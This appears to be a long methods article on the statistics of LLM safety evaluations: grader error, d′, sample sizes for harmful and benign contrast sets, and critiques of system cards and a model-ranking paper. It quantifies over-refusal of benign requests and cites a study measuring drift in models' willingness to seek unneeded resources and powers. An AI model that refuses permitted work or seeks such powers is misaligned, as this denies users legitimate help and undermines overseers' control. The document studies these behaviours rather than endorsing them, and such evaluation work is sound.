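Suppose different graders would give hit rates with a standard deviation of 3 points for the same responses, and an evaluator uses one of them to measure a hit rate of 0.90:

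| Harmful prompts | Naive standard error | Including grader choice | Naive error too small by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 4.2 points | 29% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 3.4 points | 55% |
| 1,600 | 0.75 points | 3.1 points | 76% |

Past a few hundred prompts, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the grader, and the naive interval covers the true rate less often as the test grows. Messing found the same pattern in simulations. Stronger graders may not help. In a smaller side analysis, the grader-by-item share was 23.8% for the original graders, which included a small model, and 60.6% for three frontier models.

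These figures describe an absolute rate. If the same grader scores two models, its leniency mostly cancels out in the difference between their rates, provided it is equally lenient with both.

### Why Romanou and colleagues find so much more

Messing's figure of under 0.5% for wording looks irreconcilable with the results of *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026). *Brittlebench* changed the surface form of questions from standard benchmarks and attributed about half of the variance in most open models' results to those changes. The share was above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

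Much of the gap arises because the two studies reworded different things. In the safety example, Messing varied the grader's instructions and left the tested models' responses unchanged, whereas Romanou and colleagues varied the questions given to the tested models. For paraphrased pairs, the relevant variation is in the questions, so Messing's figure is not evidence that paraphrasing a harmful request hardly affects refusals.

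The changes also differed in severity. A language model wrote Messing's rephrasings, which were fluent and kept the same task and output format. The changes in *Brittlebench* included typos, with a 50% chance for each word by default, and stray quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Its worst word-level change lowered each model's accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points on average. The worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by 1.2 points or less for seven of the eight models, but by 5.7 for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases by a language model may make a question easier by standardizing its language.

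Messing's own results on the MMLU exam suggest the same thing. The wording terms explained 2.7% of the variance, but 70% when the analysis included one faulty prompt variant. A single bad prompt can therefore change which side of this disagreement a study supports.

The two studies also divide up different quantities. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers. They ran each prompt once, so the share they attribute to wording includes run-to-run noise, which is why they call it an upper bound. Most of this share also matters less for a mean score than its size suggests. If each question appears in one wording, and rewording helps on some questions and hurts on others, the ordinary standard error already includes this variation. It leaves out only a wording effect that shifts every answer in the same direction.

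Their wording share is useful for planning because it is approximately 1 − ρ. A share of one half means a correlation of about 0.5 between wordings, and a share of one quarter means about 0.75. The correlation also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that wording strongly affected mistaken refusals when models rated how offensive a text was, but hardly affected them when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Neither *Brittlebench* nor Messing's study measured refusals of reworded harmful requests, so the safest course for a contrast set is to write a few wordings of some pairs and calculate ρ from them.

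### How grader error caps d′

Grader disagreement adds uncertainty, and grader error also biases d′ downward. Suppose a model flags every harmful prompt and no benign ones, but the grader mislabels 3% of responses in each direction. The recorded hit rate is 0.97 and the false-alarm rate is 0.03, so d′ is 1.88 + 1.88 = 3.76. No model can be expected to score higher with this grader, however many prompts the test has.

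For a model that makes mistakes, the recorded hit rate is (1 − e)H + e(1 − H), where H is the true hit rate and e is the grader's error rate. The same formula applies to F.

| Grader error in each direction | Flawless model | H = 0.99, F = 0.01 | H = 0.90, F = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No limit | 4.65 | 2.56 |
| 1% | 4.65 | 4.12 | 2.47 |
| 3% | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.31 |
| 5% | 3.29 | 3.13 | 2.16 |
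| 10% | 2.56 | 2.47 | 1.83 |

The loss is small for a mediocre model and large for a very good one, so grader error narrows the gaps between models at the top of a ranking. The models in the last two columns are 2.1 apart with a perfect grader and 1.2 apart with a grader that errs 3% of the time.

Errors in the gold labels, which record whether each prompt is harmful or benign, have the same effect. If 3% of the prompts in each category are mislabelled, a flawless model is marked wrong on all of them and again scores 3.76. Paraphrasing doesn't reduce this error, because every paraphrase of a mislabelled pair inherits the wrong label.

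### Correcting for the grader

An evaluator who knows how often the grader errs can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the correction in terms of the grader's own sensitivity and specificity, which for a hit rate are the shares of real flags and of real non-flags that it labels correctly:

corrected rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

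With 3% error each way, a recorded hit rate of 0.876 becomes (0.876 − 0.03)/0.94 = 0.90.

The sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also graded, so the paper's intervals cover both sources of error. These estimates can be quite uncertain. If people check 100 responses and find three mistakes, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. If the grader errs at the same rate in both directions, those limits put the ceiling on d′ anywhere from 2.75 to 4.6. The correction can also fail for strong models. With 3% error, it turns a recorded hit rate of 0.98 into 1.01, and d′ is undefined because a rate can't exceed 1.

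*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that graders may err more on one model's responses than on another's. Evaluators therefore need a reason to use one calibration set for both models, and in a near-tie even a modest leftover bias can favour the wrong one. Gondil found a difference in refusal style that could cause such uneven errors. Claude and GPT models often refused partially, declining one thing and offering another, while Llama mostly refused outright or complied. Counting only full refusals left Llama's prediction accuracy almost unchanged at 79.7% but cut GPT-5.2's from 88.9% to 56.8%, putting it below Llama.

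The same reasoning applies to the two halves of a pair. A grader that sees an alarming request may be more likely to label the response a refusal, which would raise H without any change in the model. A calibration set for a contrast set should therefore contain enough responses to both harmful and benign prompts to estimate a separate error rate for each. It should also include borderline responses. Gondil's spot-check of 100 examples found complete agreement on clearly safe requests, where a grader is least likely to make mistakes.

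### Panels of graders

If three graders each independently mislabel 3% of responses, their majority label is wrong about 0.26% of the time, and the ceiling on d′ rises from 3.76 to about 5.6. If they all make the same mistakes, the ceiling stays at 3.76.

Real panels seem to be closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority label from 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With graders in place of wordings, the design effect is 1 + 8 × 0.39 = 4.1, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/4.1 = 2.2 independent ones.

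Kohli's panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent graders. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped. In each of the three most similar pairs of models, the two models came from different companies. Kohli used items on which people often disagree, so graders might do better at spotting plain refusals. But agreement within a panel is poor evidence of accuracy unless people have checked a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

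Using several graders does help with differences in leniency. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded one another's answers to 80 questions. When a single randomly chosen grader scored everything, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of resamples. Rotating the five graders through the questions cut this to 20% with the same number of verdicts. One model tied for first in its own grading and came last in the panel's, so leniency does not always cancel out when the same grader scores every model.

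Rotation removes average differences between graders but not a bias they all share, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. In a contrast set, the same grader should also score both twins of a pair, and both models in a comparison. Otherwise, differences in strictness between graders could create or hide a difference in discernment.

### The mixed probit model

A single regression can handle pairs and wordings together. Lawrence DeCarlo showed in 1998, in *Signal Detection Theory and Generalized Linear Models*, that d′ and c are the coefficients of a probit regression:

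P(flag) = Φ(−c + d′ × x)

Here x is ½ for a harmful prompt and −½ for a benign one, and Φ is the inverse of z, which turns a normal score back into a probability. This gives z(H) = −c + d′/2 for harmful prompts and z(F) = −c − d′/2 for benign ones. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) leaves d′, as in the original definition.

The mixed version adds random effects, which are deviations that the model assumes come from normal distributions centred on zero. For pair i in wording j:

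P(flag) = Φ(−c + uᵢ + wᵢⱼ + (d′ + vᵢ) × x)

The effect uᵢ is high for alarming topics, which raise the chance of a flag for both twins. vᵢ is high for pairs whose twins are easy to tell apart, and wᵢⱼ is specific to one wording of one pair. Software estimates the standard deviations of these effects along with d′ and c, so the standard error of d′ accounts for clustering without a separate design effect. Adding terms for the grader or a second model requires no new theory.

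Jeffrey Rouder and Jun Lu explained in a 2005 introduction to hierarchical signal detection models that averaging over items that differ in how readily they attract a yes makes the estimate of d′ too low, and that more data do not remove the bias. Suppose topics shift a model's readiness to flag with a standard deviation of 0.75, and nothing else varies between pairs. If d′ within each pair is 3.2 and the criterion is central, the pooled rates will be H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, which give a d′ of 3.2/√(1 + 0.75²) = 2.56.

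Both numbers are correct. The 3.2 measures how well the model separates twins on the same topic, and the 2.56 measures how well its flags separate harmful from benign prompts across all topics. The gap resembles the one between the within-pair win rate and AUC. A report that uses a mixed model should state which d′ it gives.

Mixed models need more assumptions than a count of hits does. The equation above keeps the equal-variance assumption, and 20 or 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of how much pairs vary. The size of a variance component also depends on the scale. In the April version of Messing's paper, the grader-by-item share rose from 44% to 87% when the analysis moved from probabilities to log-odds, because 94% of the responses were safe.

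### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Keller and colleagues recommend this family of models, generalized linear mixed models, in NIST AI 800-3, their report for the US standards institute. Which effects belong in the error bar depends on whether one is estimating benchmark or generalized accuracy, their distinction from the first section. According to *New Report*, NIST's article about the publication, the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. Two language models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In tests on 22 language models, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they require extra assumptions.

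NIST also used the method to separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. They answered repeated questions more consistently on the table problems, but their scores varied more from one question to the next.

Results also have to generalize to other paraphrases and other graders. The table uses the earlier example of 50 pairs in six wordings, with H = 0.90 and ρ = 0.6, and the same assumed standard deviation of 3 points in graders' hit rates.

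| What the claim about the hit rate covers | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| These 50 harmful twins, in new wordings | 0.011 |
| New harmful twins, with the same grader | 0.035 |
| New harmful twins, with another grader of the same kind | 0.046 |

The naive figure of 0.017, from 300 supposedly independent responses, is wrong for all three claims.

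## How many pairs a claim needs

An evaluator planning a new test can solve the standard error formulas for the number of prompts, which depends heavily on the claim. If a model flags 90% of harmful prompts and 10% of benign ones, a couple of dozen pairs are enough to show that it can tell them apart at all. But thousands of benign prompts may be too few to show that a model's false alarms are rare enough for everyday use.

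### Model A beats model B

R. J. Connor published a sample-size formula for McNemar's test in 1987, and tools such as *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* still use it:

n = [1.96 × √p_d + 0.84 × √(p_d − δ²)]² / δ²

Here p_d is the share of prompts that will be discordant, and δ is the true difference between the models. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 0.05 and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. (For 90% power, it becomes 1.28.)

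In the earlier example, model A got 92 of 100 prompts right and model B got 86, with 14 discordant prompts. If those are the true proportions, p_d is 0.14 and δ is 0.06, so n = (0.733 + 0.311)² / 0.0036, or about 300 prompts. The original test, with 100 prompts, had only a 36% chance of reaching significance.

| Discordant share | 3-point difference | 6-point difference | 12-point difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
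| 7% | 610 | 150 | Impossible |
| 14% | 1,220 | 300 | 74 |
| 28% | 2,440 | 610 | 150 |

The result is always close to 8 × p_d/δ². Halving the difference δ therefore quadruples the number of prompts, while halving the disagreement p_d halves it. The models' accuracies do not appear in the formula. Fay likewise notes that the exact test's power depends only on the number of pairs and the two discordant probabilities. In his example, those probabilities are 50% and 30%, and 100 pairs give a power of 0.57. Connor's formula gives 0.61, because it assumes the slightly more sensitive asymptotic test, and requires 155 pairs for a power of 0.80. According to the statistics software company SAS, another formula, by Miettinen, tends to be slightly more accurate but can underestimate the number of pairs needed.

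Estimating p_d before the test is difficult. It can be estimated from a pilot or by assuming that the two models fail independently. The independence assumption usually overestimates p_d, and therefore the number of prompts needed, because models tend to fail on the same prompts. For models with accuracies of 92% and 86%, it gives a p_d of 0.20, which requires about 430 prompts.

A claim that A catches more wrongdoing than B needs 300 harmful prompts, and a claim that it also raises fewer false alarms needs a separate calculation for benign prompts. Multiple comparisons increase the number needed. If A against B is one of 36 comparisons among nine models, Holm's method may require a p-value below 0.0014, and detecting the same six-point difference then takes about 630 prompts.

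Significant results from a small test are also exaggerated. With 14 discordant items, significance requires a split of at least 11 to 3, which is an observed lead of 8 points. If the true lead is 6 points, every significant result with that many discordant items will overstate it by at least a third.

### d′ is about 2.6

For a model with H = 0.90 and F = 0.10, the variance of d′ is 5.84/N. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(5.84/N), and setting it to 0.25 gives N = 5.84 × (1.96/0.25)², or about 360 pairs. Better models need more:

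| H and F | d′ | Pairs for ±0.5 | Pairs for ±0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 1.7 | 63 | 250 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 2.6 | 90 | 360 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 3.3 | 140 | 550 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 4.7 | 430 | 1,700 |

The bottom row is only a rough guide, because 430 pairs would yield about four misses and four false alarms, and the estimate depends on those eight responses.

Many readers only need to know that d′ exceeds some minimum, not its value to within 0.25. If the true value is 2.56, showing with 80% power that it is above 2 takes about 115 pairs. Showing that one model has a higher d′ than another takes more pairs. For two models with d′ near 2.6, detecting a gap of 0.5 takes about 180 pairs if their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, and about 370 if they are uncorrelated.

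### This category is a weakness

Evaluators often break a contrast set down by topic and single out the worst topic. Suppose a model refuses 2 of the 25 benign prompts about crimes in video games. The observed refusal rate is 8%, with a Wilson interval from 2% to 25%. If the model refuses 3% of benign prompts overall, this topic could be a serious weakness or slightly better than average.

Picking the worst category after seeing the results is likely to overstate its false-alarm rate. If a model's true false-alarm rate is 3% in every category, it will refuse at least 2 of 25 prompts in any one category 17% of the time. With ten such categories, as in XSTest, at least one will reach that count 85% of the time.

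An exact binomial test needs about 160 benign prompts in a category to distinguish a true rate of 8% from a known background rate of 3% with 80% power. Correcting for ten categories raises that to about 250 prompts in each. It is usually less work to use the first test to identify the one or two worst categories, then write new prompts for those categories and test only the new prompts. The second analysis should exclude the old prompts because their results determined which categories were selected.

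*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) used this approach to test whether fine-tuning a model on bad medical advice changes its behaviour on unrelated questions. In a preliminary run, the average over seven kinds of behaviour barely changed. But the share of good answers about self-interest (whether the model declines resources and powers it does not need) fell by about 18 points, with an interval from 7 to 30. Kaplan then wrote new questions on self-interest and found a drop of 12 points (8 to 17). The weakness was real, but the first estimate was probably too high, as one would expect when a category is chosen for its bad result.

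### No false alarms

A model with a false-alarm rate of F produces no false alarms on n independent benign prompts with probability (1 − F)ⁿ. If none are observed, the 95% upper limit on the rate is the largest F for which this probability is at least 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. No false alarms in 250 benign prompts are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 1.2%, and no misses in 25 harmful prompts are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 12%.

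(This is a one-sided limit, so it is somewhat lower than the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval.)

A plan that depends on a perfect score can easily fail, even with a good model. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5% is well below 1.2%, but it has only a 29% chance of producing no false alarms on 250 prompts. A single false alarm raises the upper limit to 1.9%. To have an 80% chance of showing that this model's rate is below 1.2%, the evaluator needs about 1,100 benign prompts, which allows up to seven false alarms.

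The prompts must also be independent. Writing 50 benign twins in five wordings each gives 250 prompts, but if the model treats all wordings of a request alike, the upper limit is 6%, the same as for 50 prompts.

### When real wrongdoing is rare

A false-alarm rate at the 1.2% limit can still make most flags wrong when real wrongdoing is rare. Suppose a model monitors 100,000 conversations and one in 1,000 involves real wrongdoing. With a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and about 1,200 of the 99,900 innocent ones. About 7% of its flags (95 of roughly 1,294) are correct.

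| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 conversations | Share of flags that are right | Benign prompts without a false alarm needed to support the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 9,990 | 0.9% | 30 |
| 1.2% | 1,199 | 7% | 250 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% | 30,000 |

Improving the hit rate hardly helps. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, even if a model caught all 100 harmful conversations, only 8% of its flags would be correct. If the flag is a report to the police or an employer, the test's usefulness depends almost entirely on its benign half, which needs far more prompts than a contrast set normally has.

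The benign twins in a contrast set are designed to resemble wrongdoing, and most innocent conversations do not, so the false-alarm rate on the twins can be much higher than the rate on innocent traffic. If only 2% of innocent traffic looked like the twins, and the model never flagged the rest, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% on the twins would mean a rate of 0.024% on innocent traffic, and about 80% of flags would be correct. An evaluator who wants to predict the share of correct flags should therefore measure false alarms on a random sample of real traffic and use the contrast set to measure discernment.

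In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that Claude Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions were harmful. If one in 1,000 were harmful and the safeguards triggered in 5% of sessions, at most 2% of triggers could be correct. Two months later, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

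### No difference between two models

A company that updates a model usually wants to claim that nothing got worse. Since "no significant difference" is weak evidence for this, the company needs an equivalence test, which assumes a difference that matters until the data show otherwise. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and can claim equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. The interval is 90% because the evaluator runs two tests, each at the usual 5% level, one to show that the difference is below the margin and one to show that it is above minus the margin.

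If the models are truly equally good, 80% power requires about 8.6 × p_d/margin² prompts. With 14% discordant prompts and a margin of 5 points, that is about 480. If one model is truly 2 points worse, the test needs about 960. A company that only wants to show that an update did not make the model worse by more than the margin can use a one-sided test, which needs about 350 prompts when the models are equal.

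Kaplan's study shows how this works with real models. It fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, two small open models, on 6,000 medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all. The models then answered 30 questions about self-interest in six wordings each, and Kaplan compared every fine-tuned model with one trained only on correct answers. Two of the comparisons found almost the same small change:

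| Comparison | Change in good answers | 90% interval | Within ±5 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 75% harmful medical advice | −1.2 points | −2.9 to 0.9 | Yes |
| Llama, prudent financial advice | −1.4 points | −6.4 to 3.4 | No |

Neither change is significant. For Qwen, the data rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. For Llama, a drop of 6 points remains possible, so we can say only that the test detected no change. Kaplan acknowledges that the study did not fix the 5-point margin before the measurements. This slightly weakens the claim of equivalence for Qwen, because a margin chosen afterwards can always be made wide enough to include the result.

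The "yes" also applies only to the conditions tested. In that comparison, Qwen wrote out its reasoning before answering. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same fine-tuned model gave good answers 30 percentage points less often than the model trained on correct advice.

#### Running a model against itself

Kaplan also had each model answer every question twice and compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the self-interest questions, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. Across three groups of questions and 40 model versions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 3 of 120 comparisons, when about 6 would be expected. This is good evidence that the intervals were not too narrow for this kind of noise.

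An evaluator can do the same with any contrast set by running one model twice and carrying out the whole analysis on the results, from grading to p-values. If the two runs differ by 4 points, a 4-point lead over another model is little evidence of a real difference. But the control run doesn't measure item noise or anything else that stays constant between the two runs. When Kaplan ran the unmodified Qwen on different rented servers, its scores varied by up to about 3 points, and two runs on one server would not have revealed that variation.

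Kaplan recommends reporting the minimum detectable drift with each null result. This is the smallest true change that the test would detect with 80% power, and it equals 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). For self-interest, it was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned, because nearly all of its answers were good and varied little. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For refusals of harmful requests, which the study tested with 35 single questions, the minimum was 11 to 23 points. At a typical minimum of 20 points, detecting a 5-point change would require 16 times as many questions, or 560.

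Very low rates are even harder to compare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model, but some published changes of that size are based on replies to only eight questions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

With a limited budget, an evaluator can buy new pairs, more wordings of each pair or more runs of each wording. Adding wordings to the earlier formula for repeated runs gives the variance of the hit rate for N pairs, V wordings and R runs:

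variance of H = [item + wording/V + run/(V × R)] / N

Suppose the three components are 0.050, 0.015 and 0.025. These values are invented, but they add up to 0.09, as they must for a hit rate of 0.90. If the evaluator can afford 1,200 responses to harmful twins and writing costs nothing, the choices compare as follows:

| Pairs | Wordings | Runs | Standard error of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1 | 0.009 |
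| 200 | 6 | 1 | 0.017 |
| 200 | 1 | 6 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 6 | 4 | 0.033 |

Adding new pairs is the best choice whatever the sizes of the components, because only N divides all three terms. At worst, when the item and wording components are both zero, it is as good as the other choices.

Writing does cost something, though. A pair needs an author, and then a reviewer to confirm that one twin is really harmful and the other really benign. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a finished pair costs $30, an extra wording of both twins costs $3, and running and grading both twins once costs 10 cents. A budget of $6,000 then buys:

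| Wordings | Runs | Pairs | Standard error of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 199 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 10 | 193 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 5 | 176 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 5 | 125 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 20 | 105 | 0.022 |

The best plan in the table uses 23 fewer pairs to make room for a second wording and five runs. It is as precise as the single-run design would be with 65 more pairs. Beyond that, more wordings and runs leave room for too few pairs, and the standard error rises again.

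At some point the evaluator runs out of new pairs to write. There may be only so many distinct ways to falsify a dataset, and an author's hundredth pair may be close to a paraphrase of the tenth, so that writing it takes more work but adds little to N. With 50 pairs, one run of one wording gives a standard error of 0.042. Six wordings with five runs each lower it to 0.033, and more responses cannot bring it below 0.032. The evaluator should then find another author instead of collecting more responses.

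Repeated runs help more when comparing two models than when measuring one, as Wang's results showed. In Kaplan's comparisons, the models' own randomness made up 73% to 96% of the variation in single replies, and the grader 2% to 16%. Kaplan concludes that more questions would help more than a better grader. More runs of the same questions would also reduce the variation from the models' randomness, and they cost far less than new questions. If the components for a difference between two models were 0.010, 0.010 and 0.050, ten runs instead of one would cut the standard error by 39% on the $6,000 budget, compared with 12% for the hit rate of a single model.

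### What a system card reports

AI companies publish the results of their own harmful and benign tests in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has one test of each kind, both covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors on November 9. The table gives the 5.1 models' results without a system prompt.

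| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of benign requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 0.09% (± 0.02%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21%) | 0.01% (± 0.01%) |

The tables report rates for both harmful and harmless prompts with margins, which is better than many research papers do. But neither the tables nor the surrounding text gives the number of prompts or defines ±. It could mean one standard error or a 95% margin, which is about twice as large. Fable 5.1's harmless rate is 1.67 points below Opus 5's. Assuming the two estimates are independent, z is 4.4 if the margins are 95% intervals, and chance is a very unlikely explanation. If they are standard errors, z is 2.2, which is significant but would not remain so after correction for many comparisons.

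Fable 5.1's margin is more than four times as wide as Opus 5's, although their rates are similar. If the responses were independent, this would imply roughly one-fifteenth as many responses for Fable 5.1. Anthropic may have run the new model fewer times or calculated its margin differently, but the card gives no explanation.

The 0% refusal rate is reported without a margin of error, perhaps because the usual formula gives a margin of zero. Its meaning depends on the number of prompts, which is not reported. Zero refusals in 1,000 independent benign prompts would be consistent with a true rate as high as 0.3%, which is higher than the observed rate for either of the other models. With 50,000 prompts, the upper limit would be 0.006%, and Fable 5.1 would probably have the lowest rate of the three.

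A reader cannot combine the two columns into a d′ because they count different behaviors. On harmful requests, the test counts any response that does not help with the harm, including a safe redirection, while on benign requests it counts refusals. The card also does not describe the prompts as matched pairs.

The card also introduces a test of longer conversations about influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. If outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5, and the 160 conversations would give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

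### Required numbers by claim

Every row assumes one response per prompt, independent prompts and a grader that makes no mistakes. Rows that compare two models or rates also assume 80% power at the 0.05 significance level.

| Claim | Number needed | Further assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A catches 6 points more wrongdoing than B | 300 harmful prompts | 14% discordant items, a single comparison |
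| The same, as one of 36 comparisons | 630 harmful prompts | Holm's method at its strictest step |
| d′ is 2.6, within 0.25 | 360 pairs | H = 0.90, F = 0.10, equal variance |
| A's d′ is 0.5 higher than B's | 180 pairs | Both near 2.6, correlation of 0.5 between estimates |
| This category has a false-alarm rate of 8%, not 3% | 160 benign prompts in the category | Category chosen before the test, 3% known exactly |
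| The false-alarm rate is below 1.2% | 250 benign prompts | No false alarms at all |
| The same, allowing for a few false alarms | 1,100 benign prompts | True rate of 0.5%, 80% chance of success |
| The false-alarm rate is below 0.1% | 3,000 benign prompts | No false alarms at all |
| A and B have hit rates within 5 points of each other | 480 harmful prompts | 14% discordant items, no true difference, margin fixed in advance |
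| Misbehaviour rose from 0.4% to 0.9% | 4,000 replies from each version | No pairing between the versions |

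## Why a ranking built on 28 prompts is unstable

Some published comparisons of leading models use far fewer prompts than these. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a November 2026 paper by Mohan Gupta and Sandy Tanwisuth, ranks 13 models by d′. Its main finding, about system prompts, rests on good evidence, but the d′ scores of the three best-known models come from only 28 to 30 requests each.

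### What the system prompts changed

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority. For example, Answer prompts tell the model to be directly helpful, Refuse prompts put preventing harm first, and Evidence prompts warn against guessing. Each family has three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. Vague prompts only name the priority, explicit prompts state when it applies, and the clearest prompts add a default for uncertain cases.

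Each model answered the same requests under every system prompt and once with no system prompt. Ten open models answered the 450 requests in XSTest and 400 from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. To limit costs, the refusal analysis for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 28 to 30 XSTest requests.

System prompts mainly changed the criterion, c, which averaged 0.55 under Answer prompts and 0.30 under Refuse prompts. All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts. As clarity increased, c fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while d′ stayed almost constant at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

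The prompt families affected d′ slightly, with averages of 2.46 under Answer prompts and 2.25 under Evidence prompts. This difference of 0.21 is not directly comparable to the 0.25 range in c because the two scales are not equivalent. Lowering c by 0.25 raises both z(H) and z(F) by 0.25, while raising d′ by 0.21 takes a change of only about 0.1 in each. By that comparison, the families shifted the criterion almost two and a half times as much as discernment.

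The effect of clarity on d′ was not significant, even though the test was fairly sensitive. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.03 for the difference in d′ between two clarity levels, so an average change of more than about 0.12 is unlikely for these models and requests.

### The effect of one request

These are the top six models in the paper's list:

| Model | d′ | Requests |
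| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.08 | 28–30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.14 | 28–30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.02 | 850 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.94 | 850 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.88 | 28–30 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 2.82 | 850 |

All 13 models answered a common set of 28 requests, 8 unsafe and 20 safe. With one response per request and the log-linear correction, only a few values of d′ are possible near the top of the scale:

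| | No false alarms | 1 false alarm | 2 false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No misses | 3.57 | 3.06 | 2.77 |
| 1 miss | 2.95 | 2.43 | 2.15 |
| 2 misses | 2.57 | 2.05 | 1.77 |

One miss lowers a perfect score by 0.63, and one false alarm lowers it by 0.52. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.26, which is smaller than the effect of any single extra mistake in the table.

The published scores use many more than 28 responses per model, because each model answered every request under 73 conditions. Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled nine responses to each request within each prompt family, then averaged the d′ values for the eight families and the condition without a system prompt. Pooling raises the ceiling on d′, which is how Gemini 3.1 Pro could score above 3.57. But it adds no new requests, and it can make the score depend even more on a single request.

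With 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, a flawless model would score about 5.1 by this method. A model whose only mistake was to comply with one unsafe request every time would score 3.8, and one whose only mistake was to refuse one safe request every time would score 4.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 4.08 is therefore about what one consistent mistake would produce. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both score between 3.3, the score for always complying with two unsafe requests, and 2.7, the score for always complying with one unsafe request and always refusing one safe request. Many occasional mistakes could produce the same scores, so we can't tell from them what the models actually got wrong, but the order of the three could depend on one or two requests.

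A different sample of requests could easily reverse such an order. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, and another is wrong on 10% of each, which gives true d′ values of 3.3 and 2.6. If each model answers 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests once, and their mistakes are independent, the weaker model will score higher about 21% of the time and tie about 8% of the time. With 100 requests of each kind, it would score higher about 3% of the time. Reliably detecting a true gap of 0.26 would take roughly 670 pairs, by the previous section's arithmetic.

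### Different requests and uncertain labels

The open models also faced a different mix of requests, which probably lowered their scores. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), Stewart, Botter and colleagues analysed the responses of 81 models on HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. The average pass rate was 67% on HarmBench and 92–94% on three other datasets, including the unsafe part of XSTest.

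Suppose a model refuses 93% of XSTest's unsafe requests and 67% of HarmBench's. Its hit rate across all 600 unsafe requests in the larger test would be 76%. If its false-alarm rate stayed the same, its d′ would be 0.78 lower than on XSTest alone. That drop is about as large as the gap between GPT-6 Astra in second place and Qwen 2.5 72B in seventh.

The mix of requests can also favour one company's models. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall ability on HarmBench and still found a significant difference between them on 13 of 398 prompts. When they scored direct requests, requests with a longer context and requests for copyrighted text separately, only one such prompt remained. They suspect that the copyright prompts partly measure what a model has memorized, which has little to do with its judgement about harm.

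Grading adds uncertainty. Llama 3.1 8B, itself one of the 13 models tested, sorted each response into one of six categories without seeing the request. One person then labelled 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with the final automated label on 72 of them (68.6%).

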